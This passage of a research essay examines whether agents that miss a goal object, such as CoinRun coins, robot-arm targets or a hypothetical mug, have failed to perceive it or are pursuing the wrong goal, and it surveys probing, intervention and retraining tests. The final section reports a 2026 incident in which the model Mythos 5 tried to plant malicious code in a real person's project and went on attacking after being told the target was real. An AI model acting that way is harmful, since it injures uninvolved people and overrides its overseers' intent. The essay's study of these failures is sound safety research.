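The two studies seem to conflict on which shortcut π0.5 takes. Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the scene's original target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the requested object's old place. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. The LIBERO-Object tasks use only two training places for their target objects, so the requested object's old place is sometimes where the original target stands, and an arm that goes there could be following either shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the two places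 differ, so their result is better evidence of which shortcut π0.5 takes.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, had also blocked attention in π0.5, but on the original LIBERO tasks. Without direct access to the instruction, the action expert still succeeded in 98.0% of the Object episodes, compared with 99.5% normally. Without access to the images, it never succeeded. Blocking the direct route from the instruction made little difference in these episodes, but the later experiment with moved objects shows that this route matters a great deal when the two routes lead the arm to different places.

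How much each route matters also depends on the model. OpenVLA failed every task when Shi and colleagues blocked its direct access to the instruction, but it still completed 32.5% of the Object tasks without direct access to the images. Findings about how π0.5 fails may therefore not apply to a VLA with a different design.

### Real arms and more varied training

Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation with a single type of arm, and their blocking experiments covered two models and five tasks. The basic failure also occurs with real robots. Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5 in six real scenes, and it went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. They did not block the two routes separately in these tests, so the results do not show whether the same conflict inside the network caused the failure.

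Chen and colleagues trace the failure to the demonstrations. If an instruction always goes with nearly the same movement, a policy can learn the movement from the instruction without learning how it depends on the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind don't rule this out. Their remedy is to pair the same instruction with scenes that require different movements.

The policy evidently also needed the scenes to look clearly different in order to learn which movement belonged to each. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, restored it.

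They then tried the remedy on a real arm, training each version of the policy on 400 demonstrations. With objects in new positions, the ordinary version succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the version with the remedy succeeded in 35. As with the displaced coins in CoinRun, the improvement doesn't show whether the ordinary version failed to find the objects or failed to act on their locations.

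## Is failing to recognize the goal object already a goal failure?

Failing to recognize the goal object can already be a goal failure if nothing in the agent separates recognizing an object from heading towards it. Choosing between a perceptual explanation and a goal explanation only makes sense if identifying a coin and deciding to go to it are different steps. Modular robots are designed with that separation, but end-to-end training doesn't impose it. So when a CoinRun agent doesn't treat a displaced coin as the thing to reach, failing to recognize the coin and failing to pursue it may be the same event.

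### One signal that describes and directs

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) discusses signals of this kind in animals. It begins with a grocery list, which can direct someone to buy things or describe what they have bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case, and the list is inaccurate in the second. Desires direct and beliefs describe, but some simple signals do both. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that the chicks respond to the call directly, without first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

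A CoinRun network might contain something similar, such as a response that occurs when a yellow disc appears beside a wall and makes the agent run towards the disc. If a coin in mid-level doesn't trigger this response, the network has failed both to signal the coin and to direct the agent to it, and neither failure came first.

Millikan also suggests when the two functions can separate. A purely descriptive representation is useful only to a system that can combine it with a representation of what to do. Unlike a standard CoinRun agent, which has only one task, an agent that could fetch or avoid the coin on request would need a representation of the coin that served both tasks.

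In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that Millikan's idea, combined with the core of teleosemantics, implies that every representation both describes and directs. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explains what a representation means by its function. This implication would be a problem for Millikan's attempt to distinguish simple signals from human beliefs. The objection about CoinRun requires only the weaker claim that some networks go from image to movement without a separate recognition step. Whether a particular network does this has to be tested.

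### The behavioural position

One response is that the cause of the behaviour doesn't matter. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. If the agent competently reaches the end of the level, then reaching the end is its goal in that setting, whether or not it recognizes the coin.

The best argument for this position is that such descriptions are useful. They predict what the agent will do in the next level, apply to any learning system, and don't require decoding a network. Researchers can also use them without making claims about the mechanism. For example, when a robot arm repeats a movement from training, Chen and colleagues call the movement "retrieval-like", and explain that the label describes a match with a demonstration, not the cause of the match.

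In the CoinRun replication by Shah and colleagues, the standard agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the displaced coin invisible. They infer that it had been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end of the level. The result would be the same whether the agent failed to recognize displaced coins or was indifferent to them, so its behaviour may reveal little about the cause.

Defenders of this position also can't easily ignore causes altogether. They would have to drop a requirement from Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which excludes agents that lack a capability the intended goal needs.

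Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander, so its wandering doesn't show that it lacks the goal. An agent that cannot register the coin may be in much the same position in a level where the coin has been moved.

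The other problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, an agent that responds only to coins beside walls might have coins as its goal and be bad at recognizing them, or it might have coins beside walls as its goal and recognize them perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property. If they are right, the choice between these two descriptions may be partly a choice of model.

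### The representational position

The distinction is easier to defend for a network that tracks an object separately from choosing a destination, as the maze network and the robot policy π0.5 do. Researchers can then measure both how well the internal signal tracks the object and how much it affects movement. However, training gave both networks some incentive to learn about the object. A network might not learn to recognize an object when a shortcut works just as well.

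Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with image classifiers, using pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In one version of the training set, every bird matched its background, so the classifier could succeed from the background alone. In testing, it was right only 38.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. When a plain grey background replaced the scenery, the same classifier was right 94% of the time on the harder type of bird. A classifier trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

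The classifier had therefore learned to recognize birds, but the background usually overrode this. This is better evidence than decoding, because the classifier's own output relied on the bird once the background was gone. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved such classifiers by retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird.

The bird classifiers had a head start because they began as networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the two halves always gave the same answer in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. Information about the bottom half was still decodable with high accuracy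 when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck, a distinction much harder to learn than 0 versus 1.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that a network learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easy misleading feature slows down the learning of the intended one. It also finds that the two can end up in separate subnetworks. End-to-end training therefore sometimes produces a division that nobody designed.

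These results have mixed implications for CoinRun. A coin's simple shape should make it easy to learn. But an agent can move right without a destination, whereas the classifiers had to base their answers on something in the image.

### The deflationary position

On a third view, failing to recognize the coin and having the wrong goal are two names for relying on a feature that stopped being reliable. Image classifiers provide the best argument for this view because they don't navigate. Shah and colleagues discuss one that learned to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves appeared with snow. It then labelled any picture with snow as a wolf. Most people would say that it failed to recognize huskies, but Shah and colleagues interpret it as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Both descriptions predict only what follows from the classifier's reliance on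 snow.

Langosco and colleagues accept part of this. They write that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. But they think reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function.

Touching the coin brings the reward, which is part of the reward function, and ends the level, which is part of how the environment works. An agent that can't find the coin in its image can't use either fact, so recognizing the coin doesn't fit neatly into either category. Moving from classifiers to agents therefore doesn't settle whether failing to recognize the object that defines the reward is a goal failure.

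The experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues count against the strongest version of the deflationary position. With perfectly matched training images, some of the networks that scored 0% on the worst group had learned the harder picture, while others had not learned it well. Retraining the last layer can help only where the earlier layers already carry the information. The failures do have a common origin, as the deflationary position holds, but two networks that rely on the same shortcut can still need different fixes.

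### Two agents on the same path

Two hypothetical CoinRun agents have followed identical paths in every level so far. The *coin-blind* agent never detects displaced coins, though it would go for one if it did. The *indifferent* agent correctly identifies and locates every coin but keeps running. The table shows what each would do after three changes.

| Change | Coin-blind agent | Indifferent agent |
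|---|---|---|
| The coin becomes larger and brighter | Collects it, if the change is enough for it to register | Runs past |
| The coin fills the only way through | Runs into it, which ends the level | Runs into it, which ends the level |
| The agent's vision improves | Collects displaced coins | Runs past |

Blocking the agent's path with the coin is uninformative in the ordinary game because touching the coin counts as success. A solid coin that the agent could not collect would be more useful. The indifferent agent would jump before hitting it, while the coin-blind agent would run into it first. This would show whether an agent detected the obstacle, but not what it was trying to reach.

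On the behavioural position, the agents have the same goal in the original levels and different goals once the coin is brighter. Shah and colleagues can accept this, because they define goals relative to a setting. On the representational position, the agents differed all along, and the changes only exposed the difference. On the deflationary position, both agents learned to rely on the end of the level, and only the indifferent agent has a feature that responds to displaced coins.

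The coin-blind agent is a more clear-cut case than a real agent might be, because the usual training gives an agent no reason to pursue a coin it registers. An agent that has never registered a coin in any level has had no chance to learn to pursue one. With better vision it would notice the brighter coin but still run past it, just as the indifferent agent does. The objection is largely right about such an agent, since nothing in its network concerns coins and there is no hidden fact about whether it wants them.

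Even an agent that collected the brighter coin might be pursuing bright things rather than coins. Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching a policy in more environments cannot settle questions like this without further assumptions. Improving the agent's vision gives a different kind of evidence, because it changes the agent instead of the scene. But this also requires assuming that the change affected only vision.

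### Which repair works

One way to make the distinction practical is to define the cause by the repair. Chen and colleagues, who tested agents that follow written directions, take a failed run τ and ask what would have happened if one capability C had worked correctly at step t. Calling the corrected run τ^(C,t) and its outcome R, they define

δ(C, t) = 1 if R(τ) is failure and R(τ^(C,t)) is success, and 0 otherwise.

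A value of 1 means the error in C at step t caused the failure. Correcting perception as the coin comes into view would let the coin-blind agent succeed, but not the indifferent one. The method requires a perception output that someone can correct, which a CoinRun network doesn't have. Liu and colleagues' navigation system has one, and it succeeded more often with the kinds of target for which its perception output was more reliable.

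Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also sort the risks of advanced AI by their remedies. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system does not know that it will cause harm. Their remedies for mistakes include better capabilities, automatic checks on actions and gradual deployment. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and monitoring and access controls that treat the system as untrusted.

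The coin-blind agent makes a mistake in this sense. The indifferent agent is harder to classify, because it doesn't know that anyone wanted it to take the coin. But the paper's very broad notion of knowing includes cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, so it might cover the indifferent agent.

The cause matters less when developers can add the right situations to training, since displaced coins can teach an agent both to recognize coins and to pursue them. But Shah and colleagues (2022) point out that developers have difficulty anticipating every kind of variety an agent will need.

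### When a better model makes things worse

Improving an agent's capabilities does not always fix its behavior. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using a learned transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and a learned reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward in each state. Improving the transition model would usually make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent that valued the end wall would reach it more reliably if it got better at predicting saws and enemies.

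Neither of these models handles perception. Ngo and colleagues also describe PlaNet, an agent with a third model that estimates the current state from past images and actions. If that model leaves out the coin, improving perception may not be enough, because a reward model learns from the states that perception supplies. If those states never included a coin, the reward model may have learned to assign reward to reaching the wall, and could keep doing so after perception improves. A perception failure can thus become a goal failure, so it may matter whether perception improves before or after the agent learns its goal.

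This argument is clearest for agents with separate models. CoinRun agents have a single policy that no one designed to plan, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far such policies plan towards internal goals.

The cause of the failure also affects what CoinRun shows about more capable systems. Ngo and colleagues argue that the training algorithm, not the system itself, selects the system's goals. It favours goals that are simple and earn reward, which may not be the ones developers intended. So even a system capable enough to understand what its developers wanted might not adopt that as its goal.

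Shah and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life by booking restaurants, and keeps doing so in a pandemic even though it knows that the user would prefer video calls. Because the assistant knows what the user wants, the indifferent CoinRun agent is a crude model of it, but the coin-blind agent is not. If CoinRun agents merely fail to register displaced coins, they are much weaker evidence about what knowledgeable systems will pursue.

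A harmful outcome does need a response whatever its cause. If an agent follows a misleading bot from penalty to penalty, developers should stop it before working out why, and they can detect the behavior through monitoring without a theory of the agent's goals. Shah and colleagues recommend such monitoring, but add that developers must still work out how to change or retrain the model. To do that, they need to know whether the model lacks information or fails to use it.

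### Targets that do not exist

Some planning agents head for the wrong thing because they misjudge what is possible. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study agents with a generator, a learned model that proposes future situations, called targets, for the agent to reach. In their test game, an agent crosses a grid scattered with lava to find a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster.

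Some of the generator's targets cannot exist, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others exist but are out of reach. For example, an agent that has the sword can't drop it, so it can never return to a situation where it has no sword. An agent that accepts either kind of target may plan a route to the monster that passes through a situation it can never reach. In Zhao (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, about 3% of the generator's targets in one experiment could not exist and about 5% were out of reach.

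The proposed remedy leaves the generator alone and adds an evaluator, which learns to estimate D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g. After each move to a new state s′, it updates its estimate by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D is zero once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends without it. Estimates for unreachable targets keep growing, so the agent can reject them. The evaluator has to train on unreachable targets as well as reachable ones, or it may wrongly approve them. With the evaluator, the agents chose fewer impossible targets and did better in unfamiliar levels.

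These failures involve both capability and goals. The agent pursues an invalid target, which Zhao treats as closely related to goal misgeneralization. But it does so as a step towards defeating the monster, which is what its designers wanted, and its error is a false belief about what it can reach. Zhao argues that the evaluator reduces both kinds of failure, because judging whether a target is reachable is a capability, and rejecting bad targets stops the agent from pursuing them.

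A wrong target is therefore not enough to show that an agent values the wrong outcome. But the same remedy would not help in CoinRun. The right-hand end of the level exists and the agent can easily reach it, so an evaluator that checked only whether targets were reachable would approve that end as a target.

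## Which tests tell an agent that missed the object from one that ignored it?

Changing the scene can show that an agent detects an object and tends to go to it. If the agent doesn't react to the object however the scene is changed, it may be missing the object or detecting and ignoring it. Researchers then have to examine and alter the network itself to find out which.

An invented example shows what each test can establish. A simulated robot learns from camera images to fetch a blue mug, which always stands beside the kitchen sink in training. Touching the mug earns the reward and ends the run. At test the mug stands elsewhere in the room, but the robot steers round the chairs to the sink and stays there. Three robots do this for different reasons:

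- The *blind* robot registers a mug only if it stands beside the sink. It would drive to any mug it registered.
- The *overridden* robot registers and locates the mug anywhere and has some tendency to go to it, but a stronger tendency takes it to the sink.
- The *indifferent* robot registers and locates the mug anywhere, but this has no effect on where it goes.

The perceptual explanation is true of the blind robot, and the goal explanation of the other two. The table gives invented results for all three, starting with the tests that take the least effort. The figures are percentages of runs, except for the readout figures, which are percentages of images.

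| Test | Blind | Overridden | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the mug | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Touches an invisible mug | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Touches a much larger mug | 41 | 39 | 16 |
| Touches an invisible larger mug | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Makes a 2-metre detour to the mug | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Makes a 6-metre detour to the mug | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Touches the mug when there is no sink | 14 | 88 | 14 |
| Readout finds the mug's quarter of the room | 27 | 94 | 93 |
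| Drives to an artificial mug signal | 70 | 64 | 1 |
| Touches the mug after retraining of early layers only | 81 | 74 | 70 |
| Touches the mug after retraining of late layers only | 18 | 90 | 88 |

### Check the image that reaches the network

Researchers can start by comparing the image the network receives, after any shrinking, with the same image without the mug. If no pixel differs, the robot cannot have seen the mug at that moment, and so cannot have ignored it. This check would have shown that the thin line vanished from about half of the maze images.

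The check should cover the whole route, because an object may be visible at some distances but not at others. It should also cover each colour channel separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the background textures in their mazes were unevenly distributed across the three channels, so an object could stand out in one channel and blend into the background in another.

In the example, the mug changes the pixels for all three robots, so both explanations remain possible.

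### Change the scene

The next step is to run the robot in the same kitchens with the mug visible, invisible and absent. As with CoinRun's invisible coins, runs with an invisible mug show how often the robot touches it by accident, provided the same trained robot does every run. Runs with no mug to see or touch show the robot's full route.

The overridden robot touches a visible mug in 21% of runs and an invisible one in 12%. With 1,000 runs of each kind, that gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the mug's pixels must affect the robot's movements. The robot might still be responding to any patch of blue, so researchers should also try a blue box of the same size in the same place. The blind and indifferent robots both touch visible and invisible mugs equally often, so this test can't distinguish between them.

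If a robot misses the mug because the mug is hard to detect, a larger or brighter one should help. But it also helps a robot that sees the ordinary mug and is drawn more strongly to the sink, because a stronger signal from the mug competes better with the sink's pull. An improvement therefore doesn't show that the robot had failed to see the ordinary mug. A lack of improvement could mean that the robot is indifferent to the mug or that it can't detect even the larger one.

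Enlarging the mug does more than make it easier to see, since all three robots bump into a large invisible mug more often than a small invisible one. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally changes something relevant besides what the researchers meant to test. The fair comparison for the large visible mug is therefore the large invisible one.

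Researchers should vary position and appearance separately. Moving a blue mug away from the sink in small steps shows where a robot starts to fail. Putting a red mug or a blue bowl in the mug's original place shows which features the robot responds to. Researchers should also check that the robot can detect each replacement from its input, because in maze experiments, agents that seemed to prefer one colour often couldn't detect the other object. Researchers can repeat these comparisons on a large scale. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran more than 10 million test episodes and found differences between identically trained agents, which is a good reason to test several networks before generalizing.

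A detour is a stricter test of pursuit. Suppose researchers put the mug behind a low barrier, where the robot can see it but won't touch it by accident. The overridden robot goes round the barrier in 24% of runs when the detour adds 2 metres to its journey, and in 3% when it adds 6 metres. Even an occasional detour is strong evidence that the robot detects the mug and its rough location, and tends to pursue it.

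Failing to make a detour is weaker evidence, because neither the blind nor the indifferent robot makes one. The decline with distance is also ambiguous if longer detours also make the mug smaller in the image. To avoid this, researchers can lengthen the barrier and leave the mug where it is. Straight-line distance and travel distance had separate effects on the maze agent, and Mini and colleagues found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen other networks.

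Finally, researchers can remove the sink so that nothing competes with the mug. The overridden robot then touches the mug in 88% of runs. Similarly, removing the misleading background made it possible to see what the bird classifiers had learned. The other two robots still touch the mug only by accident. But a kitchen without a sink is also unfamiliar, so a robot that wanders around in one may be failing to navigate.

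### Ask the agent

If an agent can answer questions, researchers can ask what it has registered. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested one reasoning model and seventeen fast models, which mostly choose an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and other tasks, they asked each model what to do next and asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly.

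Correct answers suggest that the error lies in the decision only if they contain what the decision requires. Li and colleagues give a rule for checking this. Take a group S of situations in which the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient if at least one action is correct throughout the group:

⋂_{s∈S} G(s) ≠ ∅

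Asking the kitchen robot whether there is a mug in the room would fail this test, because the answer is "yes" wherever the mug is, and the robot needs the mug's location to drive to it. Researchers would also have to ask where the mug is.

Li and colleagues generated situations in which the questions did meet the rule. Some models answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but they scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to do both from the full record. A program that chose actions from the models' answers was right 96% to 100% of the time. The models could evidently extract the facts but often failed to combine them into a decision.

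Each model answered the questions separately from choosing its action, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used that fact when it chose. A wrong answer doesn't show that misreading caused a failure either, because the six most accurate models still chose a correct action 62% to 70% of the time when they got at least one fact wrong.

### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Saliency maps, which researchers also made for the CoinRun and maze agents, can look like pictures of what an agent sees. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One of the 46 was the perceptual explanation that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show this explanation to be false.

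Atrey and colleagues also tested a popular claim that an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, had learned to aim at gaps in the wall. A map that highlighted a gap seemed to support the claim. When they mirrored the brick pattern, moving the gap to the other side, the map no longer highlighted it in the same way. An agent that had learned to aim at gaps in general should have treated both gaps alike.

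Part of the problem is that many saliency maps are made by blurring or masking pixels, which produces images the game never would. The network's response to such images may be a poor guide to how it responds in ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues recommend moving the objects within the game and letting the game draw the new image. They still consider saliency maps useful for suggesting hypotheses to test.

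Even a perfectly accurate map of what influences a robot's movements couldn't distinguish a robot that fails to see the mug from one that sees it and ignores it. The mug doesn't affect where either robot drives, so the map wouldn't highlight it in either case.

### Read the object out of the network

Researchers can test whether the indifferent robot registers the mug by training a readout, a simple classifier of the network's internal activity. The readout should predict the mug's position as well as its presence, because a robot might detect the mug but get its location wrong. In the example, the readout predicts which quarter of the room contains the mug, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 27% on the blind robot and over 90% on the other two.

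A high score could mislead if the readout has learned to solve the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in a language network, using readouts that identified each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of readout to produce those labels. A readout can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Its selectivity is

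selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear readout scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the small network could memorize nearly any labels, its success was much weaker evidence about the language network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the readout relied on the relevant information or on some other pattern. Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing.

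A similar control for the robot would assign each kitchen a random quarter and use it as the label for every image of that kitchen. A readout that learns these labels well may be recognizing kitchens instead of finding mugs.

Other shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses readouts to predict whether a language model will recover the right answer from a given point in its reasoning. Because the success rate varies with position, a readout could do well from the position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among points at the same position, which preserves this shortcut and removes everything else. With the robot, researchers could shuffle the labels among images taken at the same distance from the sink.

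*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on a control task depends on the network under study as well as the readout, because accuracy dropped substantially when the activity came from a network with random weights. Training the same readout on an untrained copy of the robot's network is therefore a useful second check.

Even a selective readout shows only that the information can be decoded from the network. The indifferent robot never uses the mug's position, even though its network encodes it almost perfectly.

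A failed readout doesn't prove that the agent missed the object. The information may be in another layer, or in a form that a simple readout can't extract. Researchers can partly address this by trying a more flexible readout. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so in a study of small sequence-processing networks, and where a linear readout did poorly, the flexible one recovered nothing extra. Such a result is stronger evidence that the layer lacks the information, but the other layers still need checking.

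### Change the signal

An intervention can show whether the robot uses what it registers. Researchers could record the network activity that a mug beside the sink produces, then add it at the position for an empty patch of floor. The blind robot drives to that patch in 70% of runs and the overridden robot in 64%, while the indifferent robot almost never does.

This test and the readout together distinguish the three robots. The blind robot has no signal for a displaced mug but follows one when researchers supply it. The indifferent robot has the signal and doesn't follow it. The overridden robot has the signal and follows it when it is strong enough. If a robot had never learned to register mugs anywhere, researchers would have no signal to copy, so the test could not show what the robot would pursue.

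Researchers can also remove the mug signal, which should reduce the overridden robot's visits to the mug to the accidental rate. If its tendency to go to the sink has a separate route through the network, blocking that route should increase the visits. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in the robot policy π0.5 when they blocked the direct route from the instruction. Measuring attention can't replace such a test, because blocking that route changed the arm's behaviour a great deal but hardly changed the attention from π0.5's movement tokens to the moved object.

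The intervention needs a control in which researchers insert activity that should make no difference. In the maze experiment, the control used activity from another maze with the cheese in the same place. An artificially strong signal may also produce behaviour that a real mug would not, so researchers should try several strengths and report the weakest that works.

If deleting a single direction in a network's activity has no effect, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* argues that such a deletion doesn't test whether the network needs the information. Training a new readout after the deletion would show whether the mug's position can still be decoded.

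### Retrain one part at a time

Briefly retraining the whole network with displaced mugs could fix any of the three robots, so this test is as ambiguous here as in CoinRun. Retraining only some layers and keeping the rest fixed is more informative.

Suppose researchers retrain only the late layers. In the overridden and indifferent robots, the early layers already encode the mug's position, so the late layers can learn to use it, and these robots then touch the mug in about 90% of runs. The blind robot improves only to 18%, because the mug's position never reaches its late layers. Retraining only the last layer of the bird classifiers worked because their earlier layers already encoded the information they needed.

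Retraining only the early layers fixes the blind robot, as the perceptual explanation predicts, but it also works fairly well for the other two. The early layers can learn to respond to a mug as they used to respond to the sink, and the unchanged late layers then steer the robot to the mug. Success from retraining only the late layers is therefore stronger evidence for the goal explanation than success from retraining only the early layers is for the perceptual one.

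The comparison assumes that perception ends where researchers divide the network. If they divide it too early, the later layers still help recognize objects and may learn to detect displaced mugs during retraining. If they divide it too late, the layers that aren't retrained may already have discarded the mug's position, and a robot that ignored the mug will appear to have missed it. Researchers can repeat the test with several dividing points to see where retraining the later layers stops working.

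Researchers should also retrain the late layers on top of early layers with random weights. If that works equally well, the late layers can learn to recognize mugs by themselves, so retraining them successfully on the trained early layers is little evidence of what those early layers had registered. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of early and late retraining for a CoinRun or maze agent.

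### Correct a language-model agent's belief

With a language-model agent, researchers can supply the fact that it seems to have missed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, discusses a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, having described this person as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools, after adding to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 additions, the model attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that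 an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. The unchanged attack rate under the added information counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it didn't have the information that its target was real. But neither that result nor the model's answers to separate questions can settle what it believed when it acted. It may have accepted that the target was real and attacked anyway, or it may have talked itself back into believing that the target was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". It may also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation.
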